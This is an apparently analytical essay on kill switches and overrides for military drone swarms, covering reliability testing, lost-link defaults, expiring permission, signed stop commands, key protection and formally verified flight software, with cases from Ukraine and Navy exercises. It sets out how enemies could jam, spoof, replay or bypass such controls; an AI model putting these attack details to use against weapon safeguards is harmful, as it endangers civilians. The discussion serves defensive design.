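The Range Commanders Council requires a predicted reliability of at least 0.999 at 95% confidence. The US rule for rocket launches in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011) contained the same figure. To demonstrate this by testing alone, an army would need so many successful stops in a row that a less reliable system would have at most a 5% chance of matching them. The number of tests n follows from

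0.999ⁿ = 0.05

which gives about 2,995 tests without a single failure. One failure raises the number to about 4,740. For 0.9999, the figure needed for a swarm of 100, an army would need about 30,000 tests without a failure. By comparison, 100 successful stops in a row would support a claim of only 97%.

A system that just meets the requirement, with a true reliability of 0.999, would probably fail this test, because it has only a 5% chance of completing 2,995 stops without a failure. A system with a reliability of 0.9999 has a 74% chance. The manufacturer would therefore have to build a system considerably more reliable than the figure it wants to prove.

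Testing in flight would also be expensive, because every successful hard kill destroys or damages a drone. The parts for each small research drone used by Toumieh and colleagues cost about 2,300 Swiss francs, so 2,995 crashes could cost almost 7 million francs. An army could do most of the tests on the ground, where cutting the power breaks nothing, but ground tests would not show how a drone behaves when it loses power in the air. The army could also stop 100 drones at a time, but then 3,000 tests of the air units would include only 30 tests of the ground station.

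By default, the Range Commanders Council treats a termination system as meeting the 0.999 requirement if it follows the design rules, its components pass their tests and the complete system passes its checks before flight. The component tests include heat, cold and vibration beyond what the vehicle should encounter. This is a sensible way to build a reliable system, but the 0.999 remains a prediction because test ranges do not attempt thousands of terminations to confirm it. An army that used the same method for a swarm would have to repeat much of the work whenever it changed the drone or its supplier, and makers of cheap drones may change parts often.

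### Hard kill or soft kill

The Army system can only perform a hard kill. Restoring power to a falling drone does not save it, because the flight controller restarts with its motors disarmed. Marshall and Everson thought a soft kill would be better but left it for future work.

The danger a hard kill poses to people on the ground depends on where the drone is. A multi-rotor drone that loses its motors 100 metres up while flying at 15 metres a second takes about 4.5 seconds to fall and lands up to 70 metres further on, ignoring air resistance. The operator can roughly predict the landing point but can't steer the drone away from a house. A winged drone's landing point is harder to predict because the drone can glide. If it travels ten metres forward for each metre it descends, it can cover 3 kilometres from a height of 300 metres with its engine off. The Range Commanders Council therefore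 requires a termination to leave the vehicle unable to glide, for example by moving its control surfaces to send it out of control.

A soft kill lets the drone come down more gently and perhaps choose a clear spot. It needs more preparation when the whole swarm must return at once, as the Melbourne light show demonstrated. Giacomossi and colleagues give each drone its own altitude for the flight home to reduce the risk of collisions.

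Stopping a drone does not necessarily make its warhead safe. The fuze may have its own battery and stay armed after the flight controller loses power, in which case the impact could set off the warhead. After a soft kill, the warhead is more likely to remain intact, so someone has to approach it, possibly the enemy. If the fuze can receive an order to make itself safe, the override should send that order before cutting the power, because the drone may be unable to pass it on afterwards.

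A hard kill is better when the operator does not trust the drone's software. Its relay works independently of the flight controller, whereas a soft kill relies on the flight controller to keep the drone stable, navigate and carry out the command. A compromised drone could ignore a command to land, or report that it was landing while it continued towards its target.

An override can combine a soft kill, which orders the drone to land, with a hard kill, which cuts its power. The Range Commanders Council allows for this on test ranges, where the safety equipment may include a way to put the vehicle into a recovery mode and a way to terminate its flight. A swarm's operator could order a landing first, then cut the power of any drone that has not begun to descend after, for example, ten seconds. If the soft kill works 95% of the time, the hard kill works 99.9% of the time and their failures are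 independent, both fail on one drone in 20,000. In a swarm of 100, all the drones would then stop 99.5% of the time, and on average five would fall instead of landing.

An operator who suspects that an enemy controls the drone, or who sees it heading for people nearby, should skip the soft kill because of its ten-second wait.

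## What drones should do when no stop command can reach them

Armies are giving drones more autonomy largely because enemies jam their radio links, and a jammed drone cannot receive a stop command. Along the front in Ukraine, both sides jam so heavily that many radio-controlled drones fail before they reach their targets, according to Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*. A drone that flies without a control link avoids this problem and sends no signals that could lead the enemy to its operator. But the operator can no longer call it back, so any mechanism for stopping it has to be on board at launch.

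### Drones with no link to lose

On 6 July 2026, about six small Russian drones flew towards a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, 14 kilometres from the front. None was transmitting radio signals. One missed the station, hit the wall of an apartment building and exploded near people sheltering there. The explosion killed a 19-year-old student and two men, aged 41 and 48. Ukrainian specialists who examined the wreckage told The New York Times that the drones carried video cameras but no antennas for communicating with an operator. The operators had chosen the petrol station, and the software then selected a target there, most likely the propane tanks its developers had trained it to recognise.

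Part of this account rests on evidence from similar drones. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of the investigation, notes that reporters saw the wreckage of two drones with an Nvidia minicomputer inside, but that the article does not show the wreckage of the one that killed the three civilians. Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* points out that a drone without an antenna could have been flying a preset route, so the missing antenna does not prove that it chose its own target. The code is better evidence. It was unencrypted, so the specialists could read it, and they said it showed what kinds of target the drone was trained to attack. However, they work for one side in the war, and no outside body seems to have checked their reading.

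Without an antenna, a drone cannot receive an override, whether it follows a preset route or picks its own target. At 20 metres a second, flying 14 kilometres takes almost 12 minutes. During that time the Russian operators could not have called off the attack, even if they had learned that civilians were in the way.

The designers could have fitted the drone with a small radio receiver used only for stop commands. A receiver does not have to transmit, so it would not have given the drone away. Jamming would often have blocked the commands, but operators could still have stopped the drone occasionally.

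A cable is another way to keep the link. UNIAN, citing The Telegraph, reports that Ukraine increasingly uses drones that trail an optical fibre. Nobody can jam the fibre, and it could carry a stop command. But these drones reach only about 20 kilometres, while Ukraine's camera-guided drones can strike almost 500 kilometres from their operators without sending a signal. A swarm flying in formation would probably also tangle its cables.

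The trend is towards drones with fewer communications links. Some of Russia's V2U attack drones recovered in late 2025 no longer had the external communications equipment that would suggest an operator, Salon reports. Autonomy is also cheap. The Ukrainian company The Fourth Law sells a module, from $150, that keeps a drone locked on to its target. The company says it raises hit rates two to five times. Even if the true gain is much smaller, few armies would wait for a better override before buying the module.

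### What an enemy gains by cutting the link

Even a drone with a radio needs a default behaviour, programmed by its designer, for when the link is lost. Krists Avots, who runs a defence programme for start-ups in Latvia, has driven ground drones by remote control. According to the Latvian news site Jauns.lv (2026), he said that if the connection drops for even half a second, the drone has already hit a tree. A drone in the air usually has more time, but its software must also respond when the signal stops.

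An enemy can often cut the link at will, so the designer should ask what the enemy would gain by triggering each default response.

| Default on lost link | What the enemy gains by jamming | What else can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | Nothing, unless he has diverted the drone and wants to block a stop command | A faulty drone also continues |
| Circle | The attack pauses, and the drone becomes an easy target | Without a satellite position it drifts with the wind, and its fuel runs out |
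| Return | The drone leaves, and may lead him to the launch site | If its position is false, it may land on his side |
| Land | A nearly intact drone with its keys and warhead, if it is over his territory | Below may be water or a road |
| Self-destruct | One jammer may destroy a whole swarm | Wreckage falls on whoever is below, and a broken radio is enough to trigger it |

"Continue" is the only default that gives an enemy little reason to jam a healthy drone, and armies often choose it for the last part of an attack. Soldiers call this last-mile autonomy: an operator picks the target, and software keeps tracking it after jamming cuts the link. Ukraine's defence ministry said in September 2026 that successful strikes with AI guidance had risen tenfold since the start of the year. In its tests, each drone had to lock on to a moving vehicle from at least 500 metres away. A drone flying at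 20 metres a second covers that distance in 25 seconds. The operator can't intervene during that time if the link is jammed, but the risk is fairly small because a person has just looked at the target. Continuing is much harder to defend if the drone loses its link two hours before it arrives.

Whether swarms that lose their link should continue or destroy themselves depends on how often they are also faulty or diverted, and on how much harm they would then do. Suppose a swarm loses its link in 300 of 1,000 missions, and in three of those 300 it is also faulty or diverted and would do 100 times as much harm as the loss of a swarm. If every swarm that loses its link continues, the three runaways do as much harm as the loss of 300 swarms. If every one destroys itself, the army loses 300 swarms, so the two defaults are equally harmful.

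Returning is gentler, but a runaway may not follow the instruction to return. If a fifth of the healthy swarms were lost on the way home, that would be about 60 swarms. Returning would then be better than continuing only if it also stopped more than about a fifth of the runaways. The Fire Scout that entered Washington's airspace and the Shadow that reached Colorado both had a programmed return that failed, but people remember those flights because of the failure, so they don't show how often returns fail.

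A sequence of responses is probably better than any single one. When the link drops, the drone could block its fuze at once, circle for two minutes in case the signal comes back, and then fly home. If home is out of reach, it could erase its keys and land at a place its operator marked before launch. A short burst of jamming would then delay the mission by two minutes at most rather than end it. An enemy who keeps jamming still ends the attack, and in most cases the army has to accept that if it wants the drones to stop without an order.

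### When a stopped machine is in the way

Idling can be hazardous even for a boat, which doesn't fall when its engine stops. The Wall Street Journal's *‘We Do Fail … a Lot’* (2025), as quoted in Law in Action's blog post *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?*, describes a US Navy exercise in May 2025. The Navy was trying to launch 30 drone boats when the boats rejected their inputs and automatically idled. They became a potential hazard to other vessels, and crews towed them ashore through the night, until nine the next morning. Four sailors warned in a follow-up report of "extreme risk to force and potential for loss of life" if nobody corrected the software.

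More than a dozen boats idled during a Navy exercise, according to The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches*. The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely. Anduril, which made the software, replied that the reported failures were a tiny fraction of thousands of tests. Neither account mentions a lost link or calls the idling a precaution, so the idling may have been a programmed default or a symptom of the fault.

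A separate Navy test off California in July 2025 showed that the hazard can lead to a collision. One drone boat stalled, and while officials were trying to fix the software, another hit its side, vaulted over the deck and crashed back into the water. Reuters reported that a person with direct knowledge of the matter blamed software failures and human error.

A swarm is especially likely to have some drones stopped while others are still moving, because its members may lose their links at different moments. If ten of 25 drones start circling, the other 15 have to fly around them. The designer can reduce the risk of collision by giving each drone its own circling altitude and having it signal to its neighbours that it has stopped. Jamming may block that signal too, so the separate altitudes matter more.

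### Permission that runs out

With expiring permission, a drone may operate only as long as its operator keeps renewing its authority. The operator can stop it by no longer sending renewals, and jamming cannot prevent this because the drone doesn't need to receive a message to stop.

In Scientific American, Jonathan Zittrain proposed something similar for tanks and missiles. After a set date, the weapon would work only if it received a coded "renew" signal from one of several satellites. It would accept no "off" message that an adversary could forge. Zittrain told Popular Science that an adversary could not hack the switch to disable a weapon that nobody had stolen. At most, the hacker could keep the weapon working past its due date.

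Zittrain's point holds for forged messages but not for jamming. An enemy who blocks the renewals makes the permission lapse, and the weapon stops as if he had sent an "off" message. How hard this is depends on how long each permission lasts. To disable a tank with a one-month permission, he would have to block every renewal for weeks, and its crew could drive it away from the jamming. He could disable a drone with a one-minute permission by jamming it for a minute.

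A longer permission resists jamming better, but it also gives more time to an enemy who has taken over the drone. If the drone flies at speed v and its permission lasts for a time T after the last renewal, it can cover a distance of

d = v · T

If the control station sends a renewal every 6 seconds and the permission expires after ten missed renewals, T is 60 seconds. A captured drone flying at 20 metres a second can then travel up to 1.2 kilometres before its permission expires.

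If ordinary interference blocks 30% of the renewals, each independently of the others, the chance of losing ten in a row is 0.3¹⁰, or about 0.000006. If jamming blocks 95%, the chance is 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.6.

These are the chances for one particular series of ten. An hour's flight has 600 renewals, so such a series could begin at many points. With 30% losses, each drone has about one chance in 400 of stopping by mistake during the hour. In a swarm of 100, at least one drone would do so in about 22% of such flights. Under 95% jamming, every drone's permission expires sooner or later. The next table shows how both results change with the number of misses the designer allows.

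| Misses before expiry | Time | Distance at 20 m/s | False stop within an hour, 30% of renewals lost | Average time to a stop, 95% lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 30 seconds | 600 m | 64% | 35 seconds |
| 10 | 1 minute | 1.2 km | 0.24% | 80 seconds |
| 20 | 2 minutes | 2.4 km | almost never | 3.6 minutes |
| 50 | 5 minutes | 6 km | almost never | 24 minutes |

Going from five misses to ten is clearly worth the extra 600 metres. Going beyond ten adds almost no protection against ordinary interference. It gives the drone some extra time under jamming, but also lets a captured drone fly for longer.

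### Why the real figures are worse

In practice, messages are lost in runs. In the US Army Research Laboratory's truck test, the link dropped out for up to a few seconds at a time. The station sent about seven messages a second, so a three-second interruption would have lost about 20 in a row. A hill can block the link for longer. A drone that spends 70 seconds behind one misses at least ten renewals in a row and stops, although it has lost only 2% of the renewals in an hour's flight. If losses at that rate were independent, the chance of ten in a row would be negligible.

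Drones that fly together also lose their signals together. The calculated average of one mistaken stop in every four hours of flying, for a swarm of 100 drones, assumed that they lose their signals independently. If the whole swarm flies behind the hill, all 100 permissions may expire within seconds of each other. To choose the number of misses properly, a designer would have to record how long interruptions last over the terrain where the swarm will fly, and set the limit above most of them.

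Russia began using mesh networks, in which nearby drones relay one another's signals, in 2025. During such gaps, a swarm could relay renewals the same way, each with the operator's digital signature. One drone with a clear path to the transmitter would then keep the whole swarm going. Renewals should name the drones they apply to. Otherwise a captured drone that stays close to the swarm would receive the same permission as the rest, and the operator could stop it only by stopping them all.

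The operator could also make expiry less disruptive by issuing a one-minute permission to attack and a 30-minute permission to fly. When the first lapses, the drone blocks its fuze and turns for home, and it comes down only when the second lapses. A minute of jamming would then prevent an attack without bringing down the swarm. But an enemy who had taken over the drone could still fly it 36 kilometres at 20 metres a second and crash it into something, and he might be able to repair the fuze if he landed it.

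### False time, and an operator who keeps renewing

A drone needs a clock to tell when its permission has expired, and if it takes the time from satellites, it can receive a false time. Ramsey Faragher, who heads Britain's Royal Institute of Navigation, told The Telegraph that Russia often feeds Ukrainian drones times that are years or even decades in the past or future, according to UNIAN. He said the aim is to make the drone's computer freeze, restart or crash.

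If the permission expires at a calendar time, a false date in the future ends it immediately, and a false date in the past could extend it for years. An enemy could therefore cause a false stop or a failed stop without breaking any code. The false stop is another exception to Zittrain's "at most".

The override can count the seconds since the last renewal with its own small quartz timer, so it doesn't need to know the date or time. A timer that is wrong by 20 parts in a million gains or loses about a thousandth of a second in a minute, and less than a minute in a month. After a restart, the timer should treat the permission as expired until a new renewal arrives. If it began again with a full minute, an enemy could keep the drone going by crashing its computer every 50 seconds. The timer should sit in the override's separate hardware, so that a crash of the main computer can't restart it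 and cause a false stop.

Expiring permission also fails if the operator doesn't know that something is wrong. Renewing permission by hand 600 times an hour is impractical, so the control station has to do it automatically until the operator stops the renewals. These renewals confirm only that the link works. If a drone accepts a false satellite position, it reports that it is on course, and the station keeps renewing its permission while the drone flies to another town.

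The station could renew a drone's permission to continue only while a second source, such as radar or a camera image that matches the map, agrees with the drone's reported position. On a long flight over enemy territory there may be no radar, and sending images requires a better link than sending a short renewal message. The station could also require the operator to confirm every few minutes that the mission should continue. This would help if the operator had fallen asleep or lost the station to an enemy, but probably not if the operator was looking at a convincing false track.

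### What treaties require of mines and torpedoes

Governments dealt with weapons that nobody can call back long before drones. The eighth Hague Convention of 1907, on naval mines, prohibits three things:

- unanchored contact mines, unless they become harmless within an hour after the person who laid them loses control of them;
- anchored contact mines that do not become harmless as soon as they break loose from their moorings;
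- torpedoes that do not become harmless when they have missed their mark.

The first rule resembles a lost-link timer. Its one-hour limit suits a mine, which drifts about 3.6 kilometres in that time in a current of one metre a second, but a drone flying at 20 metres a second would cover 72 kilometres. The second rule resembles a limit on area, since a mine that has left its mooring is no longer where its owner put it. The torpedo rule would not have saved the USS Tang. A torpedo can satisfy that rule by sinking at the end of its run, and the one that hit the Tang was still running.

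Unlike the 1907 rules, Amended Protocol II to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, adopted in 1996, specifies how often the mechanism has to work. For anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery, at most 10% of activated mines may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days. Each mine also needs a backup that deactivates it, and with both mechanisms, no more than one mine in 1,000 may still work after 120 days. The same limits apply to anti-personnel mines laid by other means outside marked and guarded areas.

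If one mine in ten survives the first mechanism, the backup is allowed to fail on only one in 100 of the survivors, so it has to be much more reliable than the first. This is possible because the protocol defines self-deactivation as the irreversible exhaustion of a part that the mine needs, such as a battery, which runs down without any command or clock. Zittrain mentioned the same effect in weapons whose batteries expire and are hard to replace.

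These treaties cover mines and torpedoes, not drones in flight. But the rules for mines are a better guide than a flight manual for a drone that has crashed without exploding, because it may lie in a forest for months with a working fuze. If fuzes needed power to fire and their batteries lasted only a day, most such drones could not be detonated by a signal after that, although the explosive would still be dangerous to handle.

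### Limits on area, time and fuel

A drone can carry limits that work without any communications link. For example, the operator can store a boundary before launch, and the drone stops if it calculates that it has crossed it. This helps when a fault in the flight program makes the drone wander. It helps much less against false satellite signals, because the drone may calculate a position inside the boundary while it is actually in another country.

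Something like this may have happened in Latvia, where Ukrainian drones hit an oil depot. Modris Kairišs, who heads the Latvian armed forces' centre for unmanned systems, suggested that the drones may have attacked because the depot's tanks looked like their targets in Russia. A jammed drone has no indication that it is over Latvia, he said. If he is right, target recognition made the diversion worse, because the drones found something to attack.

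A drone that loses its satellite position can fall back on inertial navigation, estimating its position from its own movements. The error grows with distance. An error of 5 kilometres per 100 flown would reach 25 kilometres after a flight of 500. The boundary would then have to lie 25 kilometres inside the border to keep the drone out of the neighbouring country. That is a large margin near a port such as Ust-Luga, which is only a few tens of kilometres from Estonia.

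A time limit works without position data. A drone flying at 50 metres a second in still air takes 100 minutes to reach a target 300 kilometres away. If the override stops it after 110 minutes, it can overshoot by at most 30 kilometres. But a headwind of 10 metres a second stretches the flight to 125 minutes, so a 110-minute limit would stop a working drone before it arrived. A 125-minute limit would allow for the wind, but on a calm day it would let a stray drone fly 75 kilometres too far.

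Fuel sets a similar limit, which a false signal cannot extend. The fuel load needs the same margin for wind, and when it runs out, the drone comes down wherever it is. Both limits restrict how far a drone flies but not its direction, so they do little against a gradual diversion to one side. They are more useful if the fuze also stays blocked until shortly before the planned arrival. A drone that strays in the first hour would then come down before its fuze could set off the warhead.

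None of these limits would have prevented the deaths in Zaporizhzhia, because the drone had reached the area its operators had chosen and presumably had time and fuel left. Limits keep a drone out of the wrong place, but they do not ensure that its operators choose a lawful target or that its software hits the right one.

### Estonia's request to Ukraine

Stray Ukrainian drones led to a public discussion of self-destruction in 2026. In May, Estonia's defence minister, Hanno Pevkur, said that Estonia and Ukraine had already discussed "kill switches" to remotely destroy drones that leave their route, according to the Ukrainian news site Glavnoe (2026), citing Estonia's public broadcaster, ERR. After a NATO jet shot down a drone over Estonia later that month, Pevkur wanted Kyiv to route its drones well clear of NATO countries, Fakti.bg's *Air alert! NATO reports increased number of border violations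 by Ukrainian drones* (2026) reported. Ukraine does not appear to have announced any decision to fit the switches. Drones were still straying into the Baltic states in November, according to Sytas and Golubkova's *Baltic nations, Finland issue overnight drone warnings as Russia, Ukraine exchange strikes* (2026).

A remote self-destruct switch needs a communications link, which a long-range drone may not have under heavy jamming. An automatic switch needs some sign that the drone is off course. False position data hides that sign, but ordinary jamming does not, because a jammed receiver reports no position at all.

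Four Ukrainian drones, all carrying explosives, came down in Finland in March and April. Finnish investigators found that they had strayed because of strong jamming of satellite signals combined with the weather, according to a Reuters report relayed by UNIAN. If the investigators are right that it was jamming and not spoofing, an onboard rule might have worked, such as one that makes a drone turn away from the border or come down in the sea after ten minutes without a reliable position.

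Ukraine would bear the burden of such a rule, while Finland and the Baltic states would get most of the benefit. Russia could also exploit it by jamming the approaches to its ports, which would be enough to put the attacking drones in the water. A drone that checks its position against camera images of the ground would trigger the rule less often, but it would have little to compare over the open sea.

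## How to keep an enemy from using or disabling the override

Jamming can block a stop command or trigger whatever the drone is programmed to do when it loses its link. An enemy who understands the override and can send a stop command that the drones accept can bring down the swarm whenever he likes. If he captures a drone and disables its override, he can use it against its owner, who can no longer stop it. The designer therefore aims to prevent outsiders from triggering the override and to prevent anyone who captures a drone from removing it.

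Vice describes a demonstration by NICTA, an Australian research centre, in which a malicious ground station attacked two drones. One, an ordinary commercial drone, accepted a command to stop its flight software and fell. The other, which had protected software, flashed its lights to warn its pilot, moved out of the way and flew on.

Preventing an enemy from disabling the override conflicts with preventing him from using it. Suppose the flight computer detects in mid-air that the override unit no longer responds. If the drone is built to keep flying, a captor can disable the override by cutting a wire. Building it to stop instead prevents this, but then a loose plug can bring the drone down, and so can an enemy who finds a way to crash the unit by radio.

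Locking a drone after suspicious messages poses a similar problem. A drone that ignores all commands after ten wrong ones is safe from an enemy who tries to guess the right one. But the enemy can send ten wrong commands on purpose, and the drone will then ignore the operator's stop command too.

### What a protected stop command contains

The Army test system's one-byte messages are too short to include proof of who sent them. A protected stop command is longer because it carries several things for the drone to check.

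| Part of the message | What the drone checks | What this prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | Whether this station may stop the drone | Orders from a station without that right |
| Addressee | Whether the number is its own or the whole swarm's | A stop for one drone bringing down another |
| Mission number | Whether it matches the number loaded before launch | Reuse on a later flight |
| Counter | Whether it is higher than in the last accepted command | Reuse on the same flight |
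| Digital signature | Whether it fits the whole message and the operator's public key | Forgery and alteration |

The control station calculates the signature from the rest of the message and the secret key. If anyone changes a single bit, the signature no longer matches. An enemy who intercepts a command to stop drone 5 therefore can't turn it into a command to stop all 100.

An enemy can still record a signed command and transmit it again later, which engineers call a replay. The signature is genuine, so it doesn't prevent this, but the command's counter does. If the last command a drone accepted was number 41, it rejects any command numbered 41 or lower.

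A counter alone does not block every recorded command, though. Suppose the operator sends command 42, but jamming keeps it from the drones while the enemy records it near the transmitter. No drone has accepted number 42 yet, so the recording could still work a week later, when the same drones are protecting a convoy. Giving each flight a new mission number prevents this. A time stamp could also prevent it, but the override would then depend on the drone's clock, which false satellite time may set wrong.

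The counter can also block a genuine stop. If the main transmitter breaks down after command 57 and the spare starts at 1, the drones reject the spare's first 57 commands. To avoid this, the designer can give each transmitter its own key and counter.

Longer messages are also more likely to arrive damaged. A common type of signature takes 64 bytes and the other parts of the message might take 16, so a signed command has 640 bits, while a one-byte command has 8. If interference corrupts one bit in 1,000 and the radio can't repair the damage, the one-byte command arrives intact 99% of the time and the signed one only 53% of the time. Sending the signed command ten times raises the chance that at least one copy arrives intact to 99.9%.

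The repeats take a second or two on an ordinary link, but even one signature may take too long on a very slow one. In *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography* (2004), Steven Bellovin, a computer scientist who has studied the locks on nuclear weapons, gives the extreme example of submerged submarines, which receive messages at one bit a minute. At that rate, a 64-byte signature would take eight and a half hours.

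The override's own processor has to make all these checks. If the flight computer made them, a compromised one could discard a genuine stop command.

### Why drones should hold only a public key

Digital signatures take a lot of computing for a small processor, so a designer may prefer a message authentication code, which is shorter and faster. It works much like a signature, except that the same secret key makes and checks the code, so any drone that can recognise a genuine stop command can also produce one.

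If all the drones share one such key, an enemy can get it from a single captured drone. Suppose each of 100 drones has a 1% chance of coming down intact in enemy hands during a mission. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%.

| Key that each drone uses to check stop commands | What a captor can forge with it | Messages needed to stop 100 drones |
|---|---|---|
| One secret key shared by all | Stop commands to every drone | 1 |
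| A different secret key on each drone | Stop commands to the captured drone only | 100 |
| The operator's public key | Nothing | 1 |

Giving each drone its own secret key limits the damage from a capture but slows down the order to stop everything. At the Army system's rate of about seven messages a second, 100 commands would take about 14 seconds, in which a drone flying at 15 metres a second covers more than 200 metres. If the drones carry a public key instead, one signed message stops the whole swarm. The public key doesn't need to be secret, because a captor who reads it can't use it to sign commands.

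The public key on each drone needs protection against replacement. A captor who overwrites it with his own can command that drone and make it reject its owner's orders. His orders won't work on the other drones, because they still have the original key.

### Withdrawing a captured drone's keys

Each drone in a swarm also needs its own secret key to sign the positions and confirmations it sends. An enemy who captures the drone can use that key to pose as a member of the swarm. To revoke the key, the control station broadcasts a signed list of members whose messages the rest should ignore, and the drones pass the list on to one another. Each list needs a version number, or the enemy could replay an old one that doesn't include the captured drone.

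Withdrawing a captured drone's credentials only stops the other drones from trusting what it sends. The captured drone keeps its copy of the operator's public key, so it can still verify a stop command and should obey it until the captor tampers with the override.

Jamming may stop the list from reaching some drones, which will then go on trusting the captured one. Keys that expire limit this problem. If each drone's key is valid only for a single two-hour mission, an enemy who needs a day to extract it will get a key that has already expired.

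*slimIoT* (2018) describes a protocol called SCAPI, in which all members share two session keys that a leader replaces periodically. A drone that is offline while someone takes it apart should therefore end up with old keys. But a drone that has only lost its link behind a hill may also miss the new keys, and the leader is an obvious target.

The enemy may also steal the operator's secret key. The drones then need a new public key, but they can't accept one signed with the stolen key. The army can prepare for this by creating a second secret key that never leaves its base and is used only to sign replacement public keys. It has to load the public key that matches this second key onto the drones before launch.

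### Why resuming should be harder than stopping

An enemy who forges a stop command makes the army lose a mission or a swarm. If he forges a resume command, he can restart a swarm that the operator stopped because it was heading for the wrong village. If a runaway swarm does 100 times as much harm as the loss of a swarm, as in the earlier example, a forged resume command could be 100 times worse than a forged stop command. Resuming is also usually less urgent than stopping, since drones that have landed can wait.

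On the Army's test station, one switch restores power to all the drones. This is convenient for testing, but restarting an armed swarm should require more proof that the command is genuine than stopping it does.

The army could keep two secret keys in separate places, let either one stop the swarm, and require both to resume. Suppose each key, independently of the other, has a 1% chance of being in enemy hands and a 5% chance of being unavailable when the operator needs it.

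| Order | Keys required | Chance that the enemy can forge it | Chance that the operator can't give it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | Either | 2% | 0.25% |
| Resume | Both | 0.01% | 9.75% |

The drone can also send out a random number and resume only if the signed command contains it. A recording of an old command won't contain the right number. This check needs a working link in both directions, so it would be a poor requirement for stop commands.

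The strictest rule would allow no radio command for resuming, so somebody would have to reset each landed drone by hand. The army then couldn't quickly undo a false stop, which would be a serious drawback if the swarm had been protecting troops.

### When the enemy holds the drone

Marshall and Everson designed the Army's override for malfunctions. The drone's flight software can't reach the override's relay, but a captor could bypass the relay with a piece of wire. To stop a captor, the lock has to be part of something he needs and can't easily replace.

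A security chip called a Trusted Platform Module can protect keys by holding its main keys in tamper-resistant storage and never releasing them (Hsu, Hu and colleagues, *ESAU*, 2026). Software can use these keys through the chip but can't read them. The chip encrypts any other key before releasing it.

The chip also makes verified start-up possible. As the computer starts, it calculates a fingerprint of each program before running it. The chip then combines the fingerprint with the value already in one of its registers, using a hash function H, which nobody can run backwards:

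new value = H(old value, fingerprint)

The register holds the expected value only if the right programs started in the right order. The army can seal a key so that the chip releases it only when the register has that value. If a captor changes the swarm software, the drone may still start, but it won't have the key.

Hsu and colleagues note that such hardware is expensive for small devices. Akram and colleagues describe a proposal to put a secure element, a similar protected chip, on every drone in a fleet. When two drones open a connection, each receives assurance that the other is in a trusted state.

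A drone can also erase its keys when it detects a crash or an opened case. It should erase its own secret keys and its maps but keep the operator's public key, which isn't secret. If a hard knock in flight wiped the public key, the drone could no longer recognise a stop command.

Erasing the keys after a crash requires power, and the crash may have broken the battery. The designer can instead store the keys in memory that goes blank without power, but then a brief power failure in flight also erases them.

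### Locks on nuclear weapons, and an open computer

The United States protects nuclear weapons with permissive action links, locks that keep a weapon from working without the right code. President Kennedy ordered their installation in June 1962. Bellovin says the original motive was to keep America's allies from using the weapons stationed in Europe. The armed forces objected, partly because they feared the locks would make the weapons less reliable. The generals dropped their objections because they could keep locked weapons near the front with less risk that Soviet troops would capture and use them.

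Bellovin has never had a security clearance and says he knows nothing definite about how the locks work. From published papers and declassified documents, he infers that the vital secret is not inside the lock, so a captor can't find it by taking the lock apart. He also infers that the lock interrupts something every detonation needs and that a tamper-resistant skin protects the lock. After too many wrong codes, the weapon permanently disables itself. One weapons designer described bypassing the lock as extremely difficult.

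Bellovin distinguishes this kind of security from safety against accidents. A separate device in the weapon waits for a 24-bit signal showing that a person intends to use the weapon, and locks up if a single bit is wrong. The signal only has to rule out accidents, so it isn't secret. Twenty-four random bits would match it about once in 17 million tries. A drone's override needs both kinds of protection, because a signal that is unlikely to occur by accident may still be easy for an enemy to copy.

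Soldiers who are given a lock they don't want can defeat it themselves. For a time, the launch code for America's land-based missiles was 00000000. In *The secret code is 00000000* (2004), Bellovin objects that a well-known account of this confuses the missiles' launch controls with permissive action links, but the example still illustrates the risk.

A captor who breaks a permissive action link should be left with a bomb that doesn't work, but one who breaks the Army's air unit has a drone that its owner can't stop, because the relay stays closed. A drone's fuze could work like the permissive action link by requiring a code that the operator sends shortly before the attack. Jamming would then prevent the attack, but a captor who disabled the radio would not have a working warhead.

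The Russian drones launched at Zaporizhzhia used minicomputers that sell from $249 and had much less protection. Ukrainian specialists could read both the unencrypted targeting code and the terrain images stored for navigation, according to Hindustan Times. If the same memory had held a shared secret key, they could presumably have read that too. Encryption would also have hidden the best evidence of how the drones chose their targets.

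### Keeping attackers out of the flight controls

Between 2012 and 2017, DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran a programme called HACMS to find out whether mathematically proven software could keep hackers out of vehicles. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) describes how professional hackers began by attacking ordinary vehicles, with six weeks and full access to the source code. They connected to a quadcopter in flight, told it to ignore its operator, crashed the operator's computer and took control. Fisher and colleagues think the manufacturer had probably cared more about ensuring that someone could always control the drone than about keeping unauthorised people out.

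The hackers also broke into the Unmanned Little Bird, a Boeing helicopter that can fly with or without pilots. They could have crashed it or sent it anywhere they chose, according to *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*.

Researchers then rebuilt the quadcopter's software and proved, among other things, that the drone drops every message that lacks valid authentication or has the wrong format, which guards against false stops. They also proved that any valid message that reaches the drone eventually takes effect at the motor controller, which guards against failed stops. This second proof sets no time limit, however, and doesn't cover messages blocked by jamming. The hackers had another six weeks with the new version and could not break in.

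In the next phase, the quadcopter's mission computer ran seL4, a kernel (the core of an operating system) whose developers have proved that it follows its specification. The kernel kept the software for communicating with the operator separate from an ordinary Linux system that ran a camera program. This time the hackers started with full administrator rights inside Linux, as if they had already broken into it, but in six weeks they could not get out. When they attacked from there during a flight, they destroyed the camera program, but the drone kept flying normally.

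Boeing's engineers rebuilt the Little Bird's software in a similar way. In February 2017 the helicopter flew around hills in Arizona while rogue camera software and a virus from a USB stick attacked its mission computer. The safety pilot on board did not touch the controls. In the quadcopter version of this design, one small component holds the secret keys, and every command must pass through it to reach the flight computer.

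The tests did not allow physical access to the drone's hardware, which the programme assumed to be correct. Jamming was also out of scope, and no single proof covered the whole system. An enemy with a captured drone may have much longer than six weeks. *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (2025) describes a type of attack that threatens drones protected only by the HACMS approach.

Proof also takes a lot of labor. The kernel has about 10,000 lines of code. Writing it took two person-years, and proving it correct took another 11. At that rate, proving the F-35's 20 million lines correct would take about 22,000 person-years.

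An override needs far less code. The program for the Army's air unit is at most four pages long, so proving it correct might be affordable. Fisher and colleagues advise developing a program and its proof together, because existing code is harder to verify.

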